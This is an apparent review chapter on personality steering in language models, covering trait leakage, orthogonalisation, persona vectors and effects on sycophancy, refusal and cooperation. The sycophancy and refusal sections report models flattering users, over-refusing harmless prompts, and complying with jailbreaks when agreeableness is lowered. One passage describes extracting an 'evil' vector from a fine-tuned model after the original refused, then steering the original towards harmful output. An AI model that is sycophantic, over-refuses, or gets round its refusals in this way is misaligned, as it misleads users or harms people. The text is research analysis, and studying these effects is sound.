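In a space with d dimensions, the cosine between two random directions averages 0 and has a standard deviation of about 1/√d. The residual stream of Llama 3 8B has 4,096 dimensions, so the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016, and roughly 95% of random pairs have a cosine between −0.03 and 0.03. Five random vectors would therefore look almost independent. A cosine near zero is evidence about how two traits relate only if each vector can also be used to read or steer its own trait.

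Large cosines are more informative. A cosine of 0.5 is about 32 standard deviations from zero, far too large to be chance. It could still come from something the texts share other than the traits, like the exclamation marks in the earlier example of 20 texts.

### Five traits in about three dimensions

The trait directions that researchers extract overlap a lot. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025) took 5,000 high-trait and 5,000 low-trait texts for each of the Big Five from BIG5-CHAT, a public dataset of personality-labelled dialogue. At every layer, they computed the difference between the mean last-token activations of the high and low texts. They then combined the layers into one direction per trait, giving more weight to layers that separated the high and low texts well.

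Bhandari and colleagues then ran a principal component analysis on the five directions. In Llama 3 8B, the first three components accounted for 53%, 28% and 16% of the variance, or 96% in total. The total was also 96% in two Mistral AI models, and 93% in a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. They conclude that the personality traits share a low-dimensional subspace.

The baseline for the 96% figure is 75%, the share the first three components would account for if the five vectors were perpendicular and equal in length. Five points vary in at most four dimensions once their average is subtracted, so each component would account for 25%. The real overlap is the difference between 75% and 96%, which is still substantial. The analysis also covers only the five averages, which omit differences between, for instance, two extraverted texts, so the result doesn't show that everything the model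 represents about personality fits into three dimensions.

The steering vectors in this study are projections of the five directions onto such a subspace. This makes the traits harder to control independently, because five directions in a three-dimensional space can't all be at right angles to each other. Adding them in different amounts can change the activations along only three independent dimensions.

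Bhandari and colleagues steered using a combination of two layers. They chose one beforehand for each trait, by making a tiny push at every layer and measuring how much the model's next-token predictions changed, and chose the other separately for each prompt. On interview-style questions from the Big Five Inventory, steering Llama 3 8B up and down changed the intended trait's score by an average of 2.64 points on a scale from 1 to 5. The combination worked better than either layer alone. They concluded that the shared subspace enables "robust multi-trait composition", but in their main experiments they steered one trait at a time and reported only that trait's score.

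### Steering with directions at right angles

Three of the same researchers looked at the other four scores the following year. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, steered Llama 3 8B and Ministral 8B with six versions of the trait directions:

| Condition | Treatment of the directions |
|---|---|
| C0 | None |
| C1 | Reduce all overlaps together, intended as a mild version of C5 |
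| C2 | Gram–Schmidt, one trait after another |
| C3 | Remove an overlap only if the cosine is above 0.5 or below −0.5 |
| C4 | Remove half of each such overlap |
| C5 | Symmetric orthonormalisation, which removes all overlap |

The researchers steered the model up and down on each trait, and GPT-4o mini rated the answers for all five traits. The results are the differences between the ratings under upward and downward steering, so the largest possible value is 4.

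Without any treatment, steering Llama along the openness direction changed openness by 3.1 points and neuroticism by −3.5. The side effect was larger than the intended one. After full orthonormalisation the figures were 2.9 and −3.0. These are all the changes in Llama under C5, when every pair of directions was at right angles:

| Steered trait | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Neuroticism | Openness |
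|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | **3.00** | 1.25 | −0.38 | −2.50 | 1.88 |
| Agreeableness | 2.44 | **3.67** | 2.78 | −3.11 | 2.89 |
| Conscientiousness | −1.11 | 2.56 | **2.89** | −2.00 | 1.44 |
| Neuroticism | −1.63 | −3.13 | −2.50 | **3.25** | −1.38 |
| Openness | 3.00 | 2.70 | 1.90 | −3.00 | **2.90** |

In absolute value, the intended changes average 3.1 points and the unintended ones 2.2. Under C4, which left cosines as high as 0.53, the averages were 3.0 and 2.3. Removing the remaining overlap between the directions therefore barely reduced the unintended changes to other traits.

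The table also isn't symmetric. Steering agreeableness raised extraversion by 2.44, but steering extraversion raised agreeableness by only 1.25. The cosine between two directions is the same whichever comes first, so it can't explain this difference.

Results for Ministral were similar for most traits. Under C5, steering extraversion changed extraversion by 3.25 and agreeableness by 3.00. Steering neuroticism barely changed neuroticism in any condition. The 2025 paper found that this model's neuroticism score is 1.0, the lowest possible, without steering and only 2.0 with the strongest upward steering.

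After Gram–Schmidt, steering Llama towards conscientiousness lowered its conscientiousness score by 3.0 points, and steering it towards extraversion lowered its extraversion score by 3.1. Bhandari and colleagues attribute this to the order in which the procedure treats the traits, and report that the directions retained between −1.00 and 0.63 of their original signal. But Gram–Schmidt can't reverse a direction, because what remains of a vector after the subtraction is always less than 90 degrees from the original. Some standard software routines for this calculation return vectors with the opposite sign, which would account for a value of exactly −1.00.

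If that is what happened, then with the sign corrected, the direction raised conscientiousness by 3.0, lowered extraversion by 2.3, and changed each of the other traits by no more than about 0.2. Llama's conscientiousness did not move this separately from openness, agreeableness and neuroticism in any other condition. The same treatment separated the traits less well in Ministral, where conscientiousness and agreeableness both rose by 2.2.

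Orthonormalisation may also make the model's writing less fluent. Llama's fluency score fell from 5.0 to about 4.4 when the model was steered towards openness, and from 3.8 to 2.8 when it was steered away from it. Bhandari and colleagues suggest that the overlapping parts of the directions help the model write fluently. However, the higher scores come from their earlier paper, not from a new run under C0, so other differences between the two experiments could explain some of the drop.

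### Does the judge connect the traits?

An LLM judge has its own associations between traits. If it associates curiosity with calmness, it will give lower neuroticism scores whenever steering raises openness, whether or not the text shows any calmness.

This experiment seems especially prone to the problem, because the judge appears to have rated all five traits from answers to the steered trait's own questions. In the table above, every value in the openness row is a multiple of 1/10. After rounding, the values in the conscientiousness and agreeableness rows are multiples of 1/9, and those in the extraversion and neuroticism rows are multiples of 1/8. These denominators match the number of questions on each trait in the 44-item Big Five Inventory.

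If so, the neuroticism score in the openness row comes from answers about things like art and imagination. Such answers often contain little evidence about how much someone worries, so the judge has to guess. The steered model may also really have become calmer, because an answer like "nothing moves me any more" would sound unhappy to a human reader too. The experiment can't separate these explanations. A better test would be to ask the steered model separate questions about worry and have the judge rate neuroticism only from those answers. Human ratings of the side effects would also help, and Bhandari and colleagues mention the lack of human evaluation as a limitation.

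The judge's associations can't explain everything, because its scores changed quite differently depending on the direction. Conscientiousness rose under agreeableness steering but fell slightly under extraversion steering, even though extraversion and conscientiousness correlate positively in humans. GPT-4's invented characters showed the same reversal in the study by de Winter and colleagues, so language models may generally portray sociable people as less reliable than they are.

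### Leakage and the Big Two

Blas and colleagues measured side effects with a small classifier for each trait instead of an LLM judge. They steered one trait at a time at ten strengths to test how evenly it responded, and used the classifiers to score the answers on that trait and the other four.

For each pair of traits they calculated the correlation between the steered trait's scores and the other trait's scores over those ten strengths. They did this once when raising the steered trait and once when lowering it, and averaged the two to get M. The leakage λ is the average absolute value of M over all pairs of different traits:

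λ = average of |M(steered trait, other trait)|

λ was 0.4 for Qwen3 8B, for example, and 0.7 for Gemma 3 12B. Blas and colleagues describe λ as the average movement of the other traits per unit of steering, but it is a correlation, which doesn't measure the size of a movement. If extraversion goes from 2 to 3, 4 and 5 while agreeableness goes from 3.0 to 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, the correlation is 1, although agreeableness moved only a tenth as far.

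The way they selected data also pushes the correlations up. They kept only trends that a straight line fitted with an R² of at least 0.75. This excluded nearly half of the trends for unsteered traits, probably including many in which the trait hardly moved. Each remaining trend has a correlation of at least 0.87 with the steering strength, in absolute value, so any two must have a correlation of at least 0.5 with each other, also in absolute value. A model can therefore get a λ below 0.5 only if the correlations for raising and lowering a trait have opposite signs and partly cancel. So λ mainly reflects whether the side effects run in a consistent direction.

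The signs of the correlations are more useful. Blas and colleagues compared them with the trait groups found in humans, stability and plasticity (the "Big Two"). They counted a pair of traits as a match only if the sign was right in all four cases, in which they raised or lowered each trait and measured the other.

| Pair | Expected relation | Models that matched, out of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness and conscientiousness | Positive | 10 |
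| Neuroticism and agreeableness | Negative | 9 |
| Extraversion and openness | Positive | 4 |
| Neuroticism and conscientiousness | Negative | 1 |

No model matched the human pattern on all four pairs, and 24 of the 52 comparisons matched overall. This is a poor result if the models were expected to copy the human structure, but it is still well above what random signs would give, since four independent random signs would all be right only one time in 16. The models appear to have part of the human pattern, mostly around agreeableness.

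The classifiers may have a problem similar to the judge's. Statements by disagreeable people and by neurotic people both contain many complaints, so a classifier trained on one group could also react to the other. A general contrast between good and bad characters might also explain some of the links.

### Adding and subtracting vectors

*PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest claim that the directions are independent. Feng and colleagues extracted ten vectors from Qwen 2.5 7B, one for each end of each trait, such as "outgoing" and "solitary" for extraversion. For each vector, another language model wrote five pairs of opposed instructions and 40 questions. The researchers computed the vector from half of the questions, as the mean difference between answers that expressed the quality and answers that suppressed it, and kept the other half for testing.

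They describe the vectors as "approximately orthogonal", but several of the cosines they report are large:

| Pair of vectors | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Calm and dependable | 0.75 |
| Outgoing and careless | 0.64 |
| Nervous and careless | 0.60 |
| Calm and careless | −0.71 |

Each pair contains vectors from two different traits, so all four cosines would be near zero if the traits' directions were orthogonal. Feng and colleagues attribute the overlaps to stereotypes in the training data and argue that the overlaps do little harm in practice. Their experiments give that argument some support.

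In one test they steered only with the "nervous" vector. At twice its normal strength, it raised the nervousness score from 13 to 97 out of 100 and carelessness from 3 to 18. The cosine of 0.60 between the "nervous" and "careless" vectors would suggest a far bigger rise in carelessness. If the two vectors have similar lengths, steering this way moved the activations along the careless direction by 1.2 times the length of the "careless" vector. Adding the "careless" vector itself at normal strength raised carelessness to 84. Together with the results under C5, this shows that cosines predict leakage badly in both directions.

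In another test, Feng and colleagues held the "outgoing" vector at its normal strength and varied the "compassionate" one from −1 to 2. Agreeableness rose from 85 to 98, and extraversion only from 84 to 86. The results were almost the same at five neighbouring layers. They call this causal independence, but they tested only one pair of traits, and the change in agreeableness was small because the unsteered model already scored 91 on it. In Llama 3 8B, by contrast, agreeableness steering under C5 moved extraversion two-thirds as far as it moved agreeableness, though the two tests used different models, strengths and questions.

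Composition is a separate matter. Two vectors can have side effects and still combine in a predictable way, if the effect of adding both is the sum of their separate effects. Feng and colleagues tested this with "inventive" and "nervous":

| Steering | Inventive score | Nervous score | Careless score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 13.0 | 2.8 |
| Inventive vector | 88.4 | 12.8 | 3.5 |
| Nervous vector | 63.1 | 45.6 | 10.5 |
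| Both | 87.9 | 44.8 | 11.2 |
| Sum of the separate effects | 88.2 | 45.4 | 11.2 |

The last two rows are nearly identical, as composition requires. But Feng and colleagues chose this pair because the two vectors barely overlap. Adding "outgoing" to "dependable" would be a harder test, since the "outgoing" vector overlaps heavily with the "careless" vector.

They also tested combined vectors on questionnaire items rewritten as everyday scenarios. Adding "outgoing" and "compassionate" raised both traits, while subtracting "compassionate" from "outgoing" kept extraversion high and lowered agreeableness. In longer role-plays, the model first set a strength for each trait to suit the situation, and the researchers then added the five weighted vectors. An LLM judge preferred the steered replies to unsteered ones in 73% to 91% of cases, depending on the model. This shows that adding vectors can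 improve a role-play, but not that each trait reached the level the model had set.

Feng and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-4.1 mini, against three experts who rated 200 steered answers. The experts' average ratings correlated 0.91 with the judge's. However, the experts rated each answer only for the steered trait, so the check doesn't cover the side effects. When Blas and colleagues reviewed earlier steering work, they didn't count this study among those that others could replicate, although Feng and colleagues say their code is public.

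### Correcting for leakage

If effects really add up, a researcher can control traits separately without having independent directions. Suppose one unit of the extraversion vector raises extraversion by 1 and agreeableness by 0.5, and one unit of the agreeableness vector does the reverse. To raise extraversion by 1 and leave agreeableness alone, the researcher needs amounts x and y for which

x + 0.5y = 1 and 0.5x + y = 0

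The solution is x = 1.33 and y = −0.67, so pushing somewhat harder towards extraversion and subtracting some agreeableness has exactly the intended effect.

This gets harder as leakage grows. If each vector moved the other trait by 0.9 instead of 0.5, the solution would be x = 5.26 and y = −4.74. These are two very large pushes that almost cancel, so any departure from linearity would spoil the result. The same problem arises when five directions lie almost entirely in three dimensions, because some combinations of traits then require large opposing pushes. Strong steering also tends to damage the text, so the calculated correction may leave the model incoherent.

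### Training each direction on steered activations

*Controllable and Explainable Personality Sliders for LLMs at Inference Time* (Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues, 2026) offers another reason why simple combinations fail. Researchers usually train each probe on unsteered activations. When they steer several traits at different layers, steering at the first layer changes the activations that reach the second, so the second probe's direction may no longer suit them.

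Their method, Sequential Adaptive Steering, trains the probes one after another. The researchers train the first trait's probe on ordinary activations. For the second trait, they run its labelled texts through the model both normally and while steering the first trait at random strengths, then train the probe on all of the resulting activations. The third probe's training data also includes activations shifted by the first two, and so on. They choose each trait's layer by comparing the distance between high-trait and low-trait activations with the variation within each group.

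Random steering breaks up accidental correlations between traits. If the friendly texts in the training data also tend to be sociable, an ordinary agreeableness probe would give some weight to extraversion. Random extraversion steering would change that probe's score without changing the texts' agreeableness labels, so training pushes the weight towards zero. The researchers are deliberately creating unusual cases, like the two in the example of the 20 texts that allowed regression to ignore exclamation marks.

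Gram–Schmidt also removes the overlap with an earlier vector, but it uses the vector as originally added, whereas sequential training uses the shift that reaches the later layer after the layers in between have altered it. Both methods change only the later direction, so the first vector can still affect the second trait.

In the main test, Hoppe and colleagues tried to make Llama 3 8B more extraverted, more neurotic and less agreeable. GPT-4 scored Llama's short answers to questionnaire statements on a scale of 1 to 5. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model, and a sharp rise usually means the text is becoming incoherent.

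| Method | Perplexity | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 9.95 | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 |
| Sequential Adaptive Steering | 14.54 | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 |
| Separately trained probes | 27.16 | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 |
| Random layers | 14.79 | 3.30 | 2.92 | 3.83 |

Sequential training moved all three traits in the intended direction and damaged the text less than separately trained probes did, although perplexity still rose by 46%. The choice of layer mattered about as much as the training, since steering at random layers barely changed the traits.

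Hoppe and colleagues also tried applying Gram–Schmidt to the separately trained probes. At a steering strength of 1, perplexity was 17.15 with it and 17.10 without it. At 1.5, perplexity rose above 83 in both cases, but stayed at 18.65 with sequential training. This agrees with Bhandari and colleagues' finding that making the directions orthogonal after training doesn't solve the problem.

The failure of separately trained probes seems to conflict with the almost perfect addition in *PERSONA*, but the two experiments used different methods. In *PERSONA*, Feng and colleagues added two mean-difference vectors at the same layer and at normal strength, so neither vector acted on activations that the other had already changed at an earlier layer. Hoppe and colleagues applied three probe directions one after another at different layers, and at greater strength. Nobody has yet tested both methods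 on the same vectors to find out which difference matters most.

The chosen profile was partly easy to reach, because steering Llama 3 8B towards higher neuroticism also lowers agreeableness, and the profile called for both. Raising neuroticism and extraversion together is a better test, because steering either trait tends to lower the other, and the method did raise both. Hoppe and colleagues tried a few other profiles, including a "pessimistic" and a "sociable" one. A thorough test would cover all 32 combinations of high and low traits and report all five traits each time, including those meant to stay the same.

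The method fixes the order of the traits in advance, so adding a new one means retraining every probe that comes after it. As more traits become active, each one has to be weaker for the text to stay coherent.

### Merging trained weights

Researchers can also combine traits by training a LoRA adapter, a small set of weight changes, for each trait and then merging the adapters. Steering doesn't change the weights, so the results of merging adapters are weak evidence about whether trait directions are independent.

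Hoppe and colleagues tried this for the same profile by averaging three adapters. Extraversion fell by 0.12 when it should have risen, agreeableness fell by 0.22, and conscientiousness, which they had not targeted, fell by 1.11. They suggest that conflicting weight changes partly cancelled out. Averaging may also have weakened the effect more simply, because it applies each adapter at only a third of its strength. Adding the adapters instead of averaging them, or scaling the average back up, would show how much of the weakness comes from this.

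Merging seems to get harder with more traits. Bhandari and colleagues (2025) report that Sun and colleagues could adjust single traits smoothly by merging whole fine-tuned models, but lost some of that control when they merged all five traits.

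## Do trait directions alter sycophancy, refusal and other behaviours?

Making a model more agreeable, anxious or outgoing can also change how often it agrees with users, refuses requests or cooperates in a game. The size of these effects, and sometimes whether the behaviour increases or decreases, depends on the model and on how researchers change the trait. They may describe the trait in the prompt, change the model's weights or steer its activations, but only steering tests a trait direction itself.

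Much of this work concerns sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. Agreeableness is the obvious trait to suspect, because agreeable people avoid conflict. Role-play experiments linked it to sycophancy in most of the models tested, but a comparison of activation vectors pointed to extraversion instead.

### Overlap, side effects and interactions

If someone claims that the agreeableness direction "modulates" sycophancy, they could mean any of three things:

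- Overlap: the agreeableness vector and the sycophancy vector point partly the same way. The cosine between them measures this, without any steering.
- Side effect: steering agreeableness changes how often the model is sycophantic.
- Interaction: steering agreeableness changes how strongly the sycophancy vector works.

The experiments on cross-trait leakage showed that overlap between directions predicts side effects poorly. Side effects and interactions can also occur without each other. For example, the agreeableness vector might add ten percentage points to the sycophancy rate whether or not the sycophancy vector is active. Or it might have no effect by itself but double the effect of the sycophancy vector.

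An equation separates the two:

y = b₀ + b₁p + b₂q + b₃pq

The share of sycophantic answers can be modelled as y = b₀ + b₁p + b₂q + b₃pq, where p is the strength of agreeableness steering and q is the strength of the sycophancy vector. The rate without steering is b₀. Agreeableness steering alone changes the rate by b₁ per unit, and the sycophancy vector alone changes it by b₂ per unit. When both are applied, one unit of the sycophancy vector changes the rate by b₂ + b₃p, so its effect depends on agreeableness unless the interaction b₃ is zero.

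Suppose a researcher finds these rates (the numbers are invented):

| | Sycophancy vector off (q = 0) | Sycophancy vector on (q = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral agreeableness (p = 0) | 20% | 50% |
| High agreeableness (p = 1) | 30% | 80% |

Then b₀ = 20, b₁ = 10 and b₂ = 30. The rate with both is 80%, which is 20 points above the 20 + 10 + 30 = 60% we would get if the two effects added up, so b₃ = 20. The sycophancy vector adds 30 points at neutral agreeableness and 50 points at high agreeableness.

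Percentages can create or hide an interaction, because they can't go below 0 or above 100. A vector that adds 30 points to a rate of 20% can't add 30 points to a rate of 90%. Statisticians often use log-odds instead, which have no such limits:

log-odds = ln(rate / (1 − rate))

In log-odds, the four rates are −1.39, 0, −0.85 and 1.39. Agreeableness alone adds 0.54 and the sycophancy vector alone adds 1.39, so if the effects were additive, the two together would give −1.39 + 0.54 + 1.39 = 0.54, or a rate of 63%. The observed 80% is 0.85 higher in log-odds, so there is an interaction on both scales. A rate of 63% would have meant an interaction of 3 percentage points but none in log-odds.

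The estimate of b₃ combines the errors of all four conditions, so it is noisier than the estimate of a single rate. With 200 independent answers per condition, its standard error in this example is about 6 percentage points. An interaction of 20 points would be clearly detectable, but one of 10 points could easily be due to chance.

### How one vector can change another's effect

Suppose the researcher adds an agreeableness vector u and a sycophancy vector v at the same layer. The new activation is

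h′ = h + pu + qv

The sycophancy vector adds qv whatever the value of p, so any interaction has to arise in later computation.

Two vectors at right angles can together produce an effect that neither produces alone, for example when a later layer applies a threshold. Let u = (2, 0) and v = (0, 2), and suppose that a later layer adds the activation's two numbers and outputs the amount by which the sum exceeds 3, or 0 if it doesn't. Starting from (0, 0), adding either vector alone gives a sum of 2 and an output of 0, while adding both gives a sum of 4 and an output of 1.

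Adding an agreeableness vector u can weaken a sycophancy vector v through normalisation, because most language models rescale the activation to a standard size before each main step of a layer. Suppose the original activation and both vectors have length 10 and are all at right angles to one another. If the researcher adds only v, the total length is 14.1, and rescaling to length 1 leaves a component of 10/14.1 = 0.71 along v. If the researcher also adds u, the total length is 17.3 and the component along v falls to 0.58. A random vector of the same length, at right angles to the others, would have the same effect, so an experiment needs random vectors of equal length to show that agreeableness in particular is responsible.

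The model's last step, which turns scores into probabilities, is also nonlinear. Two vectors could each add a fixed amount to the score of a sycophantic answer and still seem to interact when their effects are measured in percentages, so it makes sense to check the log-odds as well.

### Persona vectors

To study how a trait direction overlaps or interacts with another behaviour, researchers need a vector for that behaviour. Many now use persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) explains how the method turns a plain description of a trait, such as "sycophantic", into opposed instructions. It then computes a mean-difference vector from the replies, as Feng and colleagues did for the Big Five.

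The method needs little more than a description of a quality, so it works for many qualities besides the Big Five. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) applied it to 240 traits, including "dramatic" and "acerbic", with 2,400 replies for each end of each trait. Researchers can build vectors for sycophancy, hallucination and extraversion in the same way and compare them directly.

The shared method could also make the vectors look alike, for the same reason as the neutral baseline in the map of 179 traits. If a model behaves much as it normally does when suppressing sycophancy or extraversion, both vectors will include a shift into role-play, which raises their cosine similarity.

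### Does the sycophancy vector overlap with agreeableness?

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2025), in *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits*, propose that sycophancy is a mixture of personality traits and that different mixtures can produce it. They used the six HEXACO traits instead of the Big Five. For each trait and for sycophancy, they made 200 contrasting pairs of prompts and computed the mean difference in activations at the middle layers of four small Llama and Qwen models (0.5 to 3 billion parameters).

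The sycophancy vector overlapped most with extraversion. It had little or no overlap with openness, conscientiousness or emotionality, the HEXACO trait closest to neuroticism. The overlap with extraversion may come from a shared tone, since sycophantic replies ("What a brilliant idea!") and extraverted ones are both often enthusiastic. Jain and colleagues plan to vary the language and style of their prompts to reduce this kind of overlap.

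The vector also overlapped noticeably with honesty-humility. This is odd because, in the HEXACO scheme, people who score low on this trait flatter others to get what they want. Jain and colleagues suggest that modesty, which is part of the trait, makes a model more sycophantic. But one of the trait mixtures they propose combines high social self-esteem and patience with low modesty.

These results are all cosines, so they measure only the overlap between directions. Jain and colleagues have planned causal tests but have not reported any. One test would add the vectors for flexibility and sentimentality and subtract the vector for inquisitiveness. They predict that this will make the model agree more often, especially with emotional statements, and that removing the mixture will lead to more polite disagreement. This test could show a side effect of the combined traits. To test for an interaction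 with the sycophancy vector, they would also have to apply that vector with and without the trait vectors.

### Agreeable characters and sycophancy

In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) used prompts to study agreeableness. They wrote 275 personas, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators, and had 13 open models with between 0.6 and 20 billion parameters play each one. Each model first rated how well 40 questionnaire statements about trust, altruism, cooperation and sympathy described the persona, which gave an agreeableness score from 0 to 1.

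The models then answered 4,950 prompts in which a user expressed an opinion and asked for agreement, for example by ending with "Don't you agree?" A program that looked for keywords and patterns scored each reply as 1 for agreement, 0.5 for partial agreement and 0 for disagreement. The average is the sycophancy rate. Agreeableness and sycophancy had a significant positive correlation in nine of the 13 models. These are some of the results:

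| Model | Correlation with agreeableness | Average sycophancy with personas | Sycophancy without a persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.87 | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| MiniCPM4 8B | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 1B | −0.20 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| gpt-oss-20b | −0.48 | 0.40 | 0.39 |

In all nine models where more agreeable characters tended to be more sycophantic, playing a character made the model less sycophantic on average. So even the more agreeable characters were usually less sycophantic than the ordinary assistant.

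The assistant may be more agreeable than most of the personas, but that doesn't seem to fully explain Llama's results. Llama's agreeableness scores averaged 0.46 with a standard deviation of 0.20, and its sycophancy scores had a standard deviation of 0.08. The best-fitting line rises by 0.87 × 0.08/0.20 = 0.35 for each point of agreeableness. For a persona two standard deviations above the average, at 0.86, it predicts a sycophancy rate of 0.05 + 0.40 × 0.35 = 0.19, about half of Llama's rate without a persona. Shah and colleagues suggest that an explicit persona gives the model a fixed point of view. Characters may also agree in unusual words that the keyword program misses.

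The size of the effect is less certain than the correlations suggest. The abstract reports an effect size of 2.33 standard deviations, which the introduction attributes to SmolLM3, but the results table lists 0.46 for that model and no more than 1.28 for any model. Many of the prompts were about ethics, politics and personal choices, which often have no correct answer, so the score measures agreement more than willingness to say false things.

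Shah and colleagues also propose a "Trait-Truthfulness Gap" to identify personas that sacrifice accuracy:

gap = (persona's sycophancy − sycophancy without a persona) × (1 + agreeableness)

This measure gives odd results when a persona is less sycophantic than the assistant, as was usually the case. If two personas are both 0.2 less sycophantic than the assistant, but one has an agreeableness of 0.1 and the other 0.9, their gaps are −0.22 and −0.38. The more agreeable persona therefore looks more truthful, even though both agree with users equally often.

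The correlations are evidence of a link between a persona's described character and the model's answers. The personas also differed in occupation, background and communication style, any of which could affect sycophancy. Shah and colleagues did not steer the activations, so the results don't show that steering along an agreeableness direction would have the same effect.

### Refusal

Lowering agreeableness in Llama 3.1 8B made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests. If agreeableness were simply a readiness to say yes, lowering it should have had the opposite effect. The experiments used two LoRA adapters for each Big Five trait, one trained to raise it and one to lower it.

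The model was also tested on jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get around its safety training, and on harmless prompts that a cautious model might refuse by mistake. Raising agreeableness made the model comply with fewer jailbreaks but refuse more harmless prompts. Raising conscientiousness slightly reduced harmful compliance and hardly changed refusals of harmless prompts.

These results may be consistent with those of the role-play study. Agreeableness includes a wish to avoid conflict, which could make a model endorse a user's political opinion, and a concern for other people, which could make it refuse to help the same user hurt someone. But the two sets of experiments used different methods and mostly different models, so this explanation needs a direct test.

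Combining higher agreeableness with higher conscientiousness gave the best results. The model complied with fewer harmful requests while refusing only a few more harmless ones. This may not be due to an interaction between the traits, because the researchers also changed the strengths of the adapters when they combined them. A weaker agreeableness adapter might have caused fewer mistaken refusals by itself. Checking this would require testing each adapter alone at the strength it had in the combination.

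The same researchers also tested whether neuroticism affects frustration. Gemma 3 27B tends to become more desperate over several turns when it can't solve a problem, and in one conversation it begged for the "nightmare" to stop. An adapter for higher neuroticism made these outbursts more frequent on impossible puzzles, and one for lower neuroticism made them less frequent. Reversing the sign of every weight change in the first adapter had much the same effect as the second adapter.

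The training procedure accounts for some of the changes. As a control, the researchers trained an adapter meant to leave all five traits unchanged. They then had users object to correct answers and counted how often Llama wrongly apologised. The control adapter changed this rate almost as much as the adapter for higher agreeableness did, so most of the apparent effect of agreeableness on apologies could come from the training. The control also affected Gemma's frustration. Comparing a trait adapter only with the original model can therefore exaggerate the trait's effect.

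Refusal can also stop researchers from extracting a vector. Zeng and colleagues could not extract an "evil" vector from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b because the model refused to write the evil examples. They instead extracted one from a version of the model that someone else had trained to put completing a task above honesty and consent. Adding this vector to the original model raised its average evil score to 62 out of 100 at the best layer.

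The standard deviation was 44, so the answers varied widely. In some, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was heading towards harmful content, then changed course and refused. Zeng and colleagues added the vector at every step, so it was still being applied when the model refused. Evidently, later computation can sometimes counteract a steering vector.

### Social skills and single features

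Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, selected one sparse autoencoder feature for each Big Five trait, used it to steer the activations, and measured behaviours that the trait's name doesn't directly describe. They used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its R1 reasoning model. The features appear to be those in *From Representations to Behaviors*, since both papers report identical results with paraphrased text.

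To steer, they multiplied the feature's direction by five times its highest recorded activation, and added or subtracted the result. They then ran part of SocialEval, a benchmark of social intelligence, in which scores run from 0 to 1. These are some of the scores:

| Steered trait | Ability | Trait lowered | No steering | Trait raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | Anger management | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
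| Agreeableness | Detail management | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Conscientiousness | Responsibility management | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Extraversion | Expressive skill | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Extraversion | Goal regulation | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Neuroticism | Capacity for trust | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Neuroticism | Creative skill | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Openness | Adaptability | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.63 |

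Zhang and colleagues argue that these shifts match the advantages and disadvantages that psychologists associate with each trait in people. Extraversion, for example, made the model better at expressing itself but worse at pursuing goals. They call this match "functional faithfulness". If they are right, the features affect more than the model's choice of words.

The evidence is suggestive but weak. Zhang and colleagues give no error bars, and some of their tasks seem to have very few questions. All the scores for organisational skill are multiples of 1/11, so that task probably had 11 questions. Raising extraversion improved the score from 0.55 to 0.64, which would be one more correct answer. The published tables also contain only "characteristic" results. With many abilities to choose from, some results will match a trait's reputation by chance, and researchers can find a psychological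 explanation for many of the others. For example, Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain in creativity under neuroticism steering to richer associations and more emotional writing.

Some of their conclusions also don't follow from the scores. They write that agreeableness improves anger management, but raising agreeableness left the score at 0.52, and only lowering it made a difference. The openness feature is harder to interpret. On a separate personality test, the share of high-openness answers only rose from 0.52 with the trait lowered to 0.54 with it raised. Adaptability differed by 0.14 between the same two settings, so the feature may have affected it through something other than openness.

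### Cooperation games

The Prisoner's Dilemma measures changes in a model's choices rather than its tone. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

*Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 in ten rounds against each of five simple programs. One always cooperated, one always defected and one chose at random. The fourth, tit for tat, cooperated first and then copied the model's previous move. The fifth cooperated until the model defected, and defected from then on. The "steering" in the title refers to prompts that listed the model's five trait scores.

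The researchers set one trait score at a time to 1 or 5 and left the other four at the model's own questionnaire averages. Agreeableness had the largest effect in all three models. When agreeableness was set to 1, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated with any opponent. This strategy can earn even a selfish player less than cooperating would. Against tit for tat, always defecting earns 5 + 9 × 1 = 14 points over ten rounds, compared with 30 for always cooperating.

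Other traits had smaller effects that varied between models. In GPT-4o, maximum extraversion increased cooperation with the program that always defected, and maximum conscientiousness reduced it. In GPT-5, every trait had a statistically significant effect when set to 5, but agreeableness remained the most important.

Telling a model its own measured personality scores was enough to make it cooperate more. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o became easier to exploit and earned slightly less against opponents that defected or chose at random. Without any personality information, GPT-5 often cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the last, which earns 9 × 3 + 5 = 32 points against tit for tat, 2 more than full cooperation. With its scores in the prompt, it cooperated almost all the time with the three programs that started by cooperating, but its cooperation with the program that always defected hardly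 changed.

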